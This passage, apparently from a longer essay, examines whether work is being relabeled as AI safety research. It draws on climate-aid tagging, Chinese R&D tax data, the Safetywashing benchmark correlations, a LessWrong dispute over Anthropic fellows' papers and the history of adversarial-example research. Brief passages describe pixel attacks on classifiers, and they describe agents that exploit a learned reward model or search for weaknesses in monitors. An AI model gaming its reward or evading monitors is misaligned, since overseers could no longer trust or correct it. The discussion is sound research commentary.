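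A language model assigned the lineage codes from titles and abstracts, and no second coder checked them. Saghi and colleagues had two people independently code a sample of the papers, but not for lineage, and they advise caution for that reason. The two people chose the same problem category for only 66% of 88 papers (a kappa of 0.62), and lineage builds on a judgment of the same kind. The codes for individual papers are much less trustworthy than the overall finding, which could still hold if the model made many errors. If it had missed as many new problems as it found, 86% of the papers would still address established ones.

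Saghi and colleagues add that research on a problem can continue without building on what was already known. Two papers can both be about program repair and share few baselines, assumptions or earlier findings. To check, someone would have to read the full papers and see whether the newer ones include comparisons with good older methods and address known limitations. The same check would be useful for old robustness problems that now go by alignment names, because researchers who search only for the new name may repeat work done under the old one.

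### Climate labels on foreign aid

Donor governments can easily look active on climate change by tagging more of their aid projects as climate-related. In 1998 the Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor countries within the OECD, introduced "Rio markers" for tagging projects. A donor gives its own project a 2 if climate is the principal objective, a 1 if it is a significant objective but not the main one, and a 0 if it is neither.

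Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, a working paper that became a journal article the following year, compared the tags with the project descriptions. They had 636,962 projects from 21 donor countries, dating from 1995 to 2008. They began with a keyword search, then went through the matches by hand and threw out most of them, because "rehabilitation" might refer to war victims and "hydro" to a study of water supplies. Finally they reread 8,854 projects that donors had tagged but the search had missed. Of the 10,414 tagged projects:

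| What the description indicated | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clear connection to climate change | 4,321 | 41% |
| Clearly no connection | 3,226 | 31% |
| Too little information to tell | 2,867 | 28% |

The projects with no connection to climate change included a Belgian "Love movie festival", a Spanish guinea pig farm and an American study of elephant calls. Belgium had also tagged a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo, apparently because someone had searched for the keyword "climate".

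Donors also failed to tag some projects that qualified. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 untagged projects with some connection to climate change. Donors had been right not to tag about 9,000 of these, because they were about adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change) and the marker then covered only mitigation (cutting or absorbing greenhouse gases). Michaelowa and Michaelowa counted adaptation as climate-related to be generous to the donors. Under a strict reading of the official definition, only 27% of the tagged projects would have qualified.

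They then tested whether politics influenced the tags. After accounting for what the projects were about, each extra percentage point of parliamentary seats held by green parties was associated with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of projects a donor tagged. A full switch from right-wing to left-wing government was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 1 percentage points, perhaps because left-wing governments were more inclined to act on climate than to exaggerate. They describe these effects as fairly small, but half a point is a lot when donors tagged only 1.6% of all projects.

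Still, their models explained at most about 15% of the variation, and countries with more effective bureaucracies tended to tag more accurately. Haste and confusion therefore probably account for some of the bad labels. A 2012 briefing paper from Germanwatch, a German environmental nonprofit, likewise listed political motives as one possible cause alongside rushed coding and unclear definitions. People who audit alignment papers should expect a similar mix of causes.

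It is even harder to tell from totals whether the work itself changed. According to the Center for Global Development's *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?*, climate finance rose from 15% of the African Development Bank's operations in 2015 to 45% in 2022, while its total operations stayed the same size. The bank may have replaced other projects with climate projects, or labeled more of its existing work as climate finance. An alignment funder who sees the share of a university's papers labeled "alignment" triple faces the same uncertainty.

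Reported growth can also come from screening more projects. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* estimates that climate finance from bilateral aid rose about fivefold between 2009 and 2022, to $22.4 billion, but the share of aid that nobody had screened for climate relevance fell considerably over the same period. Some of the climate projects in the later figures may resemble earlier ones that weren't counted because nobody had screened them.

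### Training a model to reread the projects

Malte Toetzke, Anna Stünzi and Florian Egli used a language model to classify 2.7 million project descriptions from 2000 to 2019, according to Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022). Others had trained the model on three million climate-related texts, and the team trained it further on 1,500 projects. Their total for climate finance from 2016 to 2019 was about 64% below the official one.

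They validated the model against projects that people had labeled by hand for other studies and against experts' judgments, which suggests that it applied its definition well. But that definition counted only projects focused primarily on climate, whereas donors may also tag projects with climate as a secondary objective. Some of the 64% therefore reflects different definitions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much money donors mislabeled.

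In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) studied the separate marker for adaptation, which donors began using in 2010. Other researchers had already reassessed 4,757 projects by reading their descriptions, and Borst and colleagues trained a model to reproduce those judgments. In ten-fold cross-validation, the model matched those judgments 89.8% of the time. It did well on projects where adaptation was the main objective or wasn't an objective at all (F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.94) but much worse on those where it was a secondary objective (0.60). Disputed alignment papers also tend to fall in the middle, with alignment as a secondary objective.

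Borst and colleagues called a project overreported if the donor's tag was higher than the model's. They applied the model to 46,280 tagged projects from the five largest donors and found that 75% were overreported.

Then they checked the model against better evidence. Experts working for the charity CARE had reassessed 117 projects using detailed documents that weren't in the database. The experts considered 22% of them overreported, while the model, which had only the short descriptions, put the figure at 54%. Borst and colleagues used this difference to correct their estimate. If W means that the model considers a project overreported and C means that the experts would, Bayes' theorem gives:

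P(C) = P(W) × P(C | W) / P(W | C)

P(C | W) is the chance that the experts classify a project as overreported when the model does, and P(W | C) is the chance that the model does when the experts do. Borst and colleagues estimated both from the small sample, and their ratio was about 0.43. The corrected rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.43, or about 32%. The small sample makes the 95% credible interval wide, from 20% to 48%. The correction also assumes that the ratio is the same for all 46,280 projects as for the CARE sample, which may not be true.

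More than half of the apparent overreporting disappeared once the calculation included the reviewers' fuller information. Many projects probably did involve adaptation that their one-sentence summaries didn't mention. Borst and colleagues found that the model agreed with donors more often when descriptions were longer. Japan's descriptions were especially short, with a median of 78 characters compared with 315 for the other donors, which may partly explain why its projects did so badly. The median length for all five donors also grew from 231 characters in 2010 to 345 in 2019, so an analyst could mistake the effect of longer descriptions for more honest tagging.

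The problem was worse for the French projects. In 2014 France reported 184 projects with only 53 different descriptions. One description appeared 36 times, and France had tagged half of those projects with a 1 and half with a 2, so no model that relied on the text could match more than half of those 36 tags. The model also classified 83% of that year's French projects as overreported using the original descriptions, but 34% using English translations.

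An audit of abstracts could make the same mistake and accuse researchers of relabeling when their paper's appendix contains a good alignment experiment. The remedy that Borst and colleagues used would work for papers too. Experts would read the full text of several hundred randomly chosen papers, and the audit would use their verdicts to correct the rate estimated from abstracts.

### Relabeled research spending in China

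Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, detected relabeling without reading companies' descriptions of their research. They studied China's InnoCom program, which lets high-tech companies pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of the standard 25%. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales revenue on research and development (R&D). Since 2008 the minimum has been 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. A large company that raises its R&D spending from 2.9% to 3% of revenue therefore gets the lower rate on all its profits.

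Chen and colleagues had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. When they plotted how many companies reported each level of R&D, they found a spike at each threshold, but only among companies of the size that threshold applied to. Large foreign-owned companies, which had paid low taxes anyway until 2008, showed no spike before the reform and a clear one at 3% afterward. Chen and colleagues estimated how the distribution would have looked without the program by fitting a smooth curve to the companies away from the threshold. In 2011, reported R&D among large companies near the threshold was about 25% higher than this curve implied.

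The spike alone could reflect either more research or relabeled expenses. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, along with items such as office salaries and business travel. If a company reaches the threshold by relabeling travel expenses as R&D, its other administrative expenses have to fall by the same amount. A company that reaches it by hiring engineers has no obvious reason to report less travel.

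They did fall abruptly at each of the three thresholds. The drop was 0.8% of sales for large companies, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify, and 1.4% and 1.3% of sales for small and medium companies. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they tested each group at the other groups' thresholds. Companies also didn't seem to be understating their sales, which would have been another way to raise the ratio.

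Companies that choose to cross a threshold may differ from those that stay below it, so the size of the drop isn't a direct estimate of relabeling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which companies can do more research, relabel other expenses, do both or ignore the program. They adjusted it until simulated companies reproduced the patterns in the real data for large companies, including the drop in administrative expenses. In the fitted model, an average of 24.2% of the R&D that companies reported under the program was relabeled. The share was 4.3% at the 10th percentile of companies and 42.3% at the 90th.

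That 24.2% is a share of all the R&D these companies reported, and relabeling made up a larger share of the increase. Suppose a company reports R&D of exactly 3% of sales and 24.2% of that is relabeled, so its real R&D is 2.27% of sales. In the model, the median company raised its real R&D by 16.4%. If this company did the same, it started at 1.95%. Its reported R&D then rose by 1.05 percentage points, and relabeling accounts for 0.73 of them, or about 70%. This is a rough illustration, since it combines an average for one quantity with a median for another. For a funder who wants to know what a new program bought, the share of the increase is more useful than the share of the total.

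The drop in administrative expenses could have more innocent explanations. Some companies may have cut office costs to pay for research. Others may have always done research but recorded it as general administration, then corrected their accounts once they had a reason to. Similarly, an researcher may notice that her old work was relevant to alignment all along. When Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was innocent, most of their other estimates hardly changed. They couldn't determine the true fraction.

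Chen and colleagues also simulated other tax policies, including an ordinary tax credit for R&D. The credit would buy extra research at a much lower cost than InnoCom if companies never relabeled, but at a higher cost if they relabeled as much as they did under InnoCom. Chen and colleagues argue that relabeling is easier under a credit because the authorities have to spread their audits over every company that claims it, whereas a threshold lets them concentrate on fewer companies. By analogy, an alignment funder might get more new research from a few grants whose experiments it checks closely than from many small grants awarded based on their proposals.

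### Why alignment is harder to audit

In the aid and tax studies, donors and companies had already recorded the label, donors by entering a 0, 1 or 2 and companies by filling in the R&D line of a tax return. The researchers only had to estimate the actual content. Alignment papers have no such entry, so the analyst has to infer the label from the author's prose, using one of several competing definitions of safety, and then estimate the content as well, with errors in both. A conference could remove the need to infer the label by asking authors to choose their paper's main purpose from a list and publishing the answers.

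Aid auditors also have an official definition from the OECD. To qualify for the adaptation marker, a project's documents must state adaptation as an objective, and the project must contain specific measures aimed at it. This would be a good rule for alignment papers, since it tests framing and content separately. Marlow's 2025 paper would meet the first requirement but not the second. Even so, Development Initiatives points out that there are no rules on what countries can report as climate finance, and that the resulting figures differ wildly. No body in alignment has the OECD's standing, so Marlow could reject an auditor's verdict by preferring a broader definition.

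The Chinese method is the hardest to copy because it relies on companies recording each expense in only one category. When a company moves an expense into R&D, another category shrinks, and an economist can look for that drop. Marlow can describe the same paper as robustness research to one audience and alignment research to another without causing a similar drop in her other work. An analyst could count her papers on each subject per year to see whether the "alignment" ones replaced the "robustness" ones, but they would do so whether she had renamed her old project or dropped it for a new one.

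## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures general capability

Chen and colleagues could detect relabeled spending in China without reading how companies described it, and benchmark scores allow a similar check on safety research. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many papers count as safety research because they report a higher score for truthfulness, fairness or resistance to attack. If that score rises whenever developers train a bigger model, the improvement may be ordinary machine learning progress relabeled as safety research.

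In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested how closely models' scores on each safety benchmark followed the models' general capability.

### From a table of scores to a capability score

They began with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardized every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

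Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). If v₁ to v₁₂ are the weights and zᵢ₁ to zᵢ₁₂ are model i's standardized scores, then:

capability score of model i = v₁zᵢ₁ + v₂zᵢ₂ + … + v₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the first principal component, a weighted sum of a model's scores on these benchmarks, works as a general measure of capability. The last step was to rank the models by capability and by safety score, and to compute the correlation between the two rankings.

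Here is a made-up example with five models and only two capability benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge test | Math test | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 70% |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 42 | 85% |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 45 | 50% |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 60 | 60% |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 68 | 40% |

The tests have means of 60 and 30, and both have a standard deviation of 14.1, so Model A's standardized scores are −1.41 and −0.71. Two positively correlated benchmarks always get equal weights, 0.71 each, which gives A a capability score of −1.5. The capability score captures 85% of the variance in the two tests.

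If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation (without ties) is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The quiz ranks the models in the same order as capability, except that B and C are swapped, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / 120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, the squared rank differences add up to 30, so ρ is −0.5. A developer could expect a higher quiz score just from training a more capable model, but not better resistance to jailbreaks.

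### Which benchmarks followed capability

Ren and colleagues ran the analysis separately on 26 chat models and 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, which are far behind today's.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.40 low. These are some of their results for chat models, scored so that higher means safer:

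| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
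| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to elicit harmful content | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behavior in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They found similar results when they compared benchmark scores with the amount of computation used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the chat models. For TruthfulQA, the correlation with training computation was 0.83.

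A benchmark's name was a poor guide to how strongly it correlated with general capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes what is right and MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −0.37 for the half with questions too ambiguous to answer and 0.77 for the half with clear answers. BBQ included the clear questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind and other developers reported scores on them as safety results.

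For calibration, the mathematics explains the difference. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. For a model that is equally confident in every answer, it comes to:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. An overconfident model with 80% accuracy and 90% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, which is better. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure based on the first term alone. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration techniques on one model if neither changes its accuracy.

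### Later tests on other models and benchmarks

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeated these findings without retesting them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected new data for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and keeping 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. They found that scores on ethics and bias benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other benchmarks for the same concept. Their overall findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so the entanglement doesn't seem to be limited to one generation of models.

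They also devised a test for a single benchmark:

R = average |ρ| with benchmarks for a suspected concept − average |ρ| with other benchmarks for its stated concept

For BBQ accuracy, with bias as the stated concept and reasoning as the suspected one, R was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

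Desai and colleagues call this a "relabeling test", but they mean changing the label on a benchmark. A positive R doesn't show that BBQ's creators renamed old reasoning research.

Scoring format complicates all such comparisons. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if a language model graded the answers to both, and that this mattered more than whether they were about the same concept. Some of TruthfulQA's correlation with capability could therefore come from its multiple-choice format, which several of the capability benchmarks share. Format can't fully explain the correlation, because a language model grades MT-Bench, which correlated with capability nearly as strongly.

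The choice of models matters too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another safety benchmark also disappeared, as the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

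The sample in *Safetywashing* was larger but still small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.40 among 26 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, and the true uncertainty is greater because some of the models are closely related. The interval for TruthfulQA's 0.81 is about 0.62 to 0.91. The contrast between TruthfulQA and jailbreak resistance is therefore well supported, but a benchmark near the 0.40 cutoff could easily fall on either side.

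The R-Judge result also depended on the scoring rule, so any claim about whether the benchmark measures capability has to specify the score. Across the same 20 models, balanced accuracy, which weights harmless and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The benchmark's headline score is F1 for the "unsafe" label. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on it, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

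Safety also probably isn't a single property that either follows capability or doesn't. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. TruthfulQA belonged to a factor that was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how strictly models refuse harmful requests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes other recent work that found similar disagreement among safety benchmarks.

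### What a correlation says about relabeling

A high correlation between benchmark scores and general capability is good evidence that the scores add little to what you could guess from a model's capability. It isn't evidence of what the benchmark's creators used to study. They may have written every question from scratch because they were worried about deceptive AI, and found only later that capable models do well on the benchmark.

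Marlow's case shows that whether work is relabeled and whether its benchmark measures general capability are separate questions. Ren and colleagues also tested 63 image classifiers with a standard pixel attack much like hers, and found a correlation of −0.42 between accuracy under attack and accuracy on ordinary images. Her measure therefore counts as something other than capability, although her 2025 paper is relabeled. If a translation researcher started to study how people can supervise models that know more than they do, and tested her ideas on QuALITY, she would have redirected her research, but her benchmark would fail the test.

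Her experiments might still be sound. If she keeps the model fixed and varies only how people supervise it, a gain on QuALITY can't come from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but think norms about controlling for capability are too weak to last. They cite research on classifying corrupted images, where early papers proposed measures that controlled for capability but later work drifted away from them.

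For a single paper, comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability is more informative. In the made-up table, the best-fitting line gives 10 more quiz points for each unit of capability. Suppose a new training technique raises a model's quiz score by 8 points and its capability score by 0.6. The capability gain alone predicts 6 of the 8 points, so the other 2 might be specific to truthfulness. An author who reports only the 8 points may be presenting a mostly general improvement as a safety result.

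Even a strong correlation across models may not mean that capability causes the higher safety scores, because the companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. The base models provide a partial check, since they haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Among them, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA scores and 0.64 with MT-Bench scores, so differences in later training probably don't explain most of the correlation for those two benchmarks.

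A property that improves with capability can still be important. People who ask a chatbot about their medication need true answers, whether the accuracy comes from safety research or from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should prioritize problems that bigger models won't fix. That is reasonable advice if the other problems keep shrinking as models grow and the remaining errors are tolerable. The researchers also propose defining AI safety as research goals that are empirically separable from capability. Under that definition, a topic could stop being safety research because a new generation of models happened to be good at it.

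A correlation near zero is even easier to overinterpret. Ren and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin flips would have no relation to capability or to safety.

Strong negative correlations raise a different problem. WMDP scores correlate with capability as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively, because a model scores worse the more it knows about weapons. Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as unsuited to safetywashing, since making a model more capable doesn't raise its score. Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of a correlation because they want to know whether two benchmarks measure different things, and by that standard WMDP looks a lot like a knowledge test. Both positions make sense for their own purposes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that the same ability lets a model tutor chemistry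 students and help someone cause harm. The danger depends on who uses the model and in what setting, which a correlation between test scores can't measure.

### What "safetywashing" means

The word "safetywashing" became common among alignment researchers after a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong proposed it in 2022, though a commenter remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. It was modeled on "greenwashing", as when an oil company spends little on a butterfly preserve and millions on advertising it. The contributor predicted that as alignment attracted more money, more people would have an incentive to make their projects look more helpful to alignment than they were, and gave the example of a startup that wanted to train AI to operate every kind of software and called this the safest path to general intelligence.

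One reply recommended a questionnaire in which authors would explain how their paper reduces existential risk, to give critics something specific to attack. Another commenter objected that authors can invent such an explanation for almost any AI paper, and that the form would encourage people to write about safety even when they have nothing to say about it.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" more narrowly, to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress, intentionally or not. They suggest that it arises from companies' public relations, from researchers who frame their work to please grantmakers, and from a habit of treating anything by a safety team as safety research. They write that some of that work is "one reframing and a new author list away" from passing as an ordinary capabilities paper. This is close to an accusation of relabeling, but their correlations don't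 test it, and they don't estimate how often each cause occurs.

### The dispute over the Anthropic fellows

In August 2025, the two meanings came into conflict on LessWrong. An Anthropic employee had encouraged people to apply to the company's Fellows Program, which Anthropic says provides funding and mentorship for work on some of its highest-priority AI safety questions. A commenter warned applicants that two papers from the previous round weren't primarily about safety.

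One was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it longer. It included a test related to self-preservation, but the critic said most of the paper had nothing to do with safety. In a post about the paper, Anthropic warns that longer reasoning may reinforce "problematic reasoning patterns" and asks how models can "maintain alignment" with different amounts of computation. Defenders said the paper continued a several-year project with strong links to safety.

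Most of the argument over content was about the other paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which introduced a way to train models on tasks without supplied correct answers. The critic thought few research topics would do more to increase capabilities. The paper used TruthfulQA as evidence of truthfulness and Alpaca, a set of instructions, as evidence of helpfulness and harmlessness. The critic replied that TruthfulQA tests knowledge of common misconceptions, and that Alpaca can't show whether a model avoids harm because almost all its requests are innocent, such as designing a sudoku puzzle.

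The critic had also heard people defend the paper as scalable oversight, but rejected that argument because the method rewards answers for being consistent with one another, and a model with bad goals can be perfectly consistent. The critic added that if this counted as safety research, so would any technique that uses AI to help train AI. Another commenter later described a possible connection to scalable oversight and found it fairly plausible. If people can't label hard tasks reliably, a model trained on their labels may learn to exploit their mistakes, and a method that needs no labels could avoid this.

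The critic called the program's branding a central example of safetywashing, then clarified that the researchers probably hadn't done it on purpose. One defender said the term didn't apply under either meaning. This defender counted at least four of the round's six papers as aimed at safety, and noted that the paper on unsupervised elicitation openly advertised its benefits for capabilities. The defender also argued that the original meaning includes intent, so "accidental safetywashing" makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another defender knew several of the researchers, was confident they cared about safety, and thought the critics just disagreed with them about what would help.

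Others replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious deception either. They argued that people whose employer stands to make billions can talk themselves into believing that profitable research is also safe, and that outsiders should be free to consider that possibility without meeting a higher standard of proof. The 2022 proposal gives each side some support, since it says that the most central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but also that some people who put up hotel signs about reusing towels earnestly care.

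Neither paper's text shows what the researchers were thinking. The critic's objection to TruthfulQA is easier to check, and the correlation of 0.81 supports it, because it means that capability largely predicts how well a model scores on TruthfulQA. To find out whether the new method did more than increase capability, someone would have to apply it to a fixed model and compare the gain in truthfulness with the gain on ordinary capability tests. Even if the whole gain came from capability, that alone wouldn't amount to relabeling, and nobody in the thread showed that the researchers had done the same work earlier under another name.

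## Adversarial robustness: an old problem with a new justification?

Earlier work under another name is easy to find in adversarial robustness. Researchers have run versions of the same experiment since 2013 and given several different reasons for it.

### How small changes fool a classifier

An image classifier uses the brightness of an image's pixels to score every possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. An attacker who can inspect the classifier can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or slightly darker would lower the score of the right label, then change every pixel accordingly.

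A simplified classifier shows how tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each value by 0.03, about 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. If every change pushes the score down, it falls by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 30. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but attackers can repeat the calculation in small steps.

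In the standard experiment, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is. The attacker looks for:

the change δ that maximizes L(x + δ, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The researcher reports the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed input x + δ. Researchers usually can't find the worst δ exactly, so they search for it with an attack, and a weak attack makes a defense look more robust than it is. By 2018, retesting had shown that 18 proposed defenses were less robust than first reported.

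### Changing reasons for one experiment

That count comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which also describes how the experiment began. Researchers first studied small changes to images to understand why neural networks make surprising mistakes, not for security reasons. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues then proposed the fixed limit on changes as an easily scored toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems.

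Within a few years, dozens of papers presented defenses against small input changes as a way to secure deployed systems. Other researchers had been studying attacks on spam filters since at least 2004, but the new literature mostly developed without close connections to their work.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list three common reasons for testing defenses. The first is to stop real attackers. The second is to find rare failures: a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas someone deliberately looking for the fault may find it. The third is to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. They add that the test should depend on the reason for it. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders who can't inspect it needs a different evaluation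 from someone measuring the worst-case behavior of a car's vision system. So if an author changes the justification but keeps the old evaluation, that evaluation may not suit the new justification.

The argument from advanced AI is also older than it may look. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that developers may train an agent to earn a high score from a second model that has learned to recognize what people want. If the second model has the same weakness as an image classifier, the agent may find situations that score extremely well but nobody wanted. No human attacker is involved, because the agent finds the weakness through its own search for a high score.

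### Comparing the claimed threat with the assumed attacker

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether the attacker in the experiments of security-motivated defense papers resembled the attacker described in the introduction. In well over fifty papers, they found nearly the same setup, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small mathematical distance. They then examined five threats that such papers had cited.

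| Threat | Why the assumed attacker doesn't fit |
|---|---|
| Altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash | The attacker has no need for subtlety and could cover the sign or knock it over |
| Getting malware past a detector | The attacker can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working |
| Fooling face recognition at a checkpoint | If a guard is watching, the disguise has to fool the guard too; if not, the attacker can change far more than a few pixels |
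| Making a traffic camera misread a license plate | A person may review the photo, so it's better to make the plate unreadable to everyone |
| Making a bank machine misread a check | A teller can compare the image with the transaction, so ordinary forgery may work better |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes. People who stream pirated boxing matches, for instance, have to get past copyright filters, but their viewers don't mind obvious cropping. The limit this research places on pixel changes also doesn't capture what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

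Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the mismatch with two small experiments on a handwritten-digit classifier that used the best defense then available. When they changed only the background of the images, leaving the digits readable, the classifier got every image wrong. They typically needed about six tries to cause an error when they instead drew a line at random across the image.

An attacker could also submit unaltered images until the classifier got one wrong. Several defenses increased the number of errors on ordinary images, which would make this easier. Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper, disagreed in print with part of this argument. He thought security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models, so a defense might be worth some loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

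Gilmer and colleagues compared papers' framing with their content by hand, years before language models could do the reading. Their main finding is convincing because readers can check the logic of each threat for themselves. The work is less useful as a measurement because many papers didn't state their assumptions, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from the evaluations. They also didn't publish a paper-by-paper coding or report how many papers cited each threat.

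They also did not track individual authors. Some people who wrote about security may have entered the field because of it, and so had no earlier description to replace. But the history of the field as a whole looks a lot like relabeling, because researchers gave a toy problem a security justification while keeping the rules of the experiment much the same.

Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers either study realistic attackers or give a different reason for studying small changes to inputs. They found it appealing to present defenses against such changes as contributions to machine learning instead of security. Marlow could have followed that advice in 2019 by removing the stop sign examples from her introduction.

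Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, defended the small-change experiment on narrower grounds. They agreed that it is "highly limited", but argued that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly also fail against realistic attackers. That is a good reason to use the experiment to rule out weak defenses, but it doesn't show that a model that passes is secure. Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best defenses, which developers had trained directly on small changes, seemed not to work against other kinds of attack.

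### The dispute over whether robustness is safety research

Riedel and Deibel named robustness as an example of technical safety, but they used a counterfactual criterion partly to keep out papers on adversarial examples. They wanted to help people motivated by the safety of transformative AI find each other's work, and a large literature with other motives could have swamped their database, whose core held only about 360 items. In the same year, the survey *AI safety* (2020) included adversarial robustness as one of the field's areas.

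*Concrete Problems* offers only partial support for Marlow's kind of work, although it is often cited as counting robustness as safety. One of its five problems is robustness to distributional shift, which means that a system should cope with conditions that differ from its training, or at least detect them. For example, a cleaning robot that learned its methods in a factory might use dangerously harsh chemicals in an office. Amodei and colleagues mention adversarial examples as one route to reward hacking, but they list attacks on machine learning systems under "Security", a related topic outside their five problems.

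*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) went further and made robustness, including adversarial robustness, one of four branches of safety research. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The paper's stated reason was that people will rely on AI to detect intruders and malware, and the detectors will fail if adversaries can deceive them. It also urged researchers not to focus too heavily on small changes to images, and to study visible changes and attacks that the defender hasn't seen before. Marlow's 2025 paper is close to the kind of work *Unsolved Problems* urged the field to move beyond, and it wouldn't count as alignment in its scheme, which makes alignment a separate branch.

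A follow-up post that Hendrycks co-wrote openly justifies many of the same research areas as ways to reduce existential risk. It explains that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk. The post argues that future AI systems may pursue goals set by a learned model of human values, and that other systems may monitor for destructive behavior. Both the values model and the monitors would have to withstand a powerful system searching for their mistakes. Images are useful for practice because attacks on them are especially strong. An analyst who had only the 2021 paper could therefore have underestimated the concern about advanced AI behind it.

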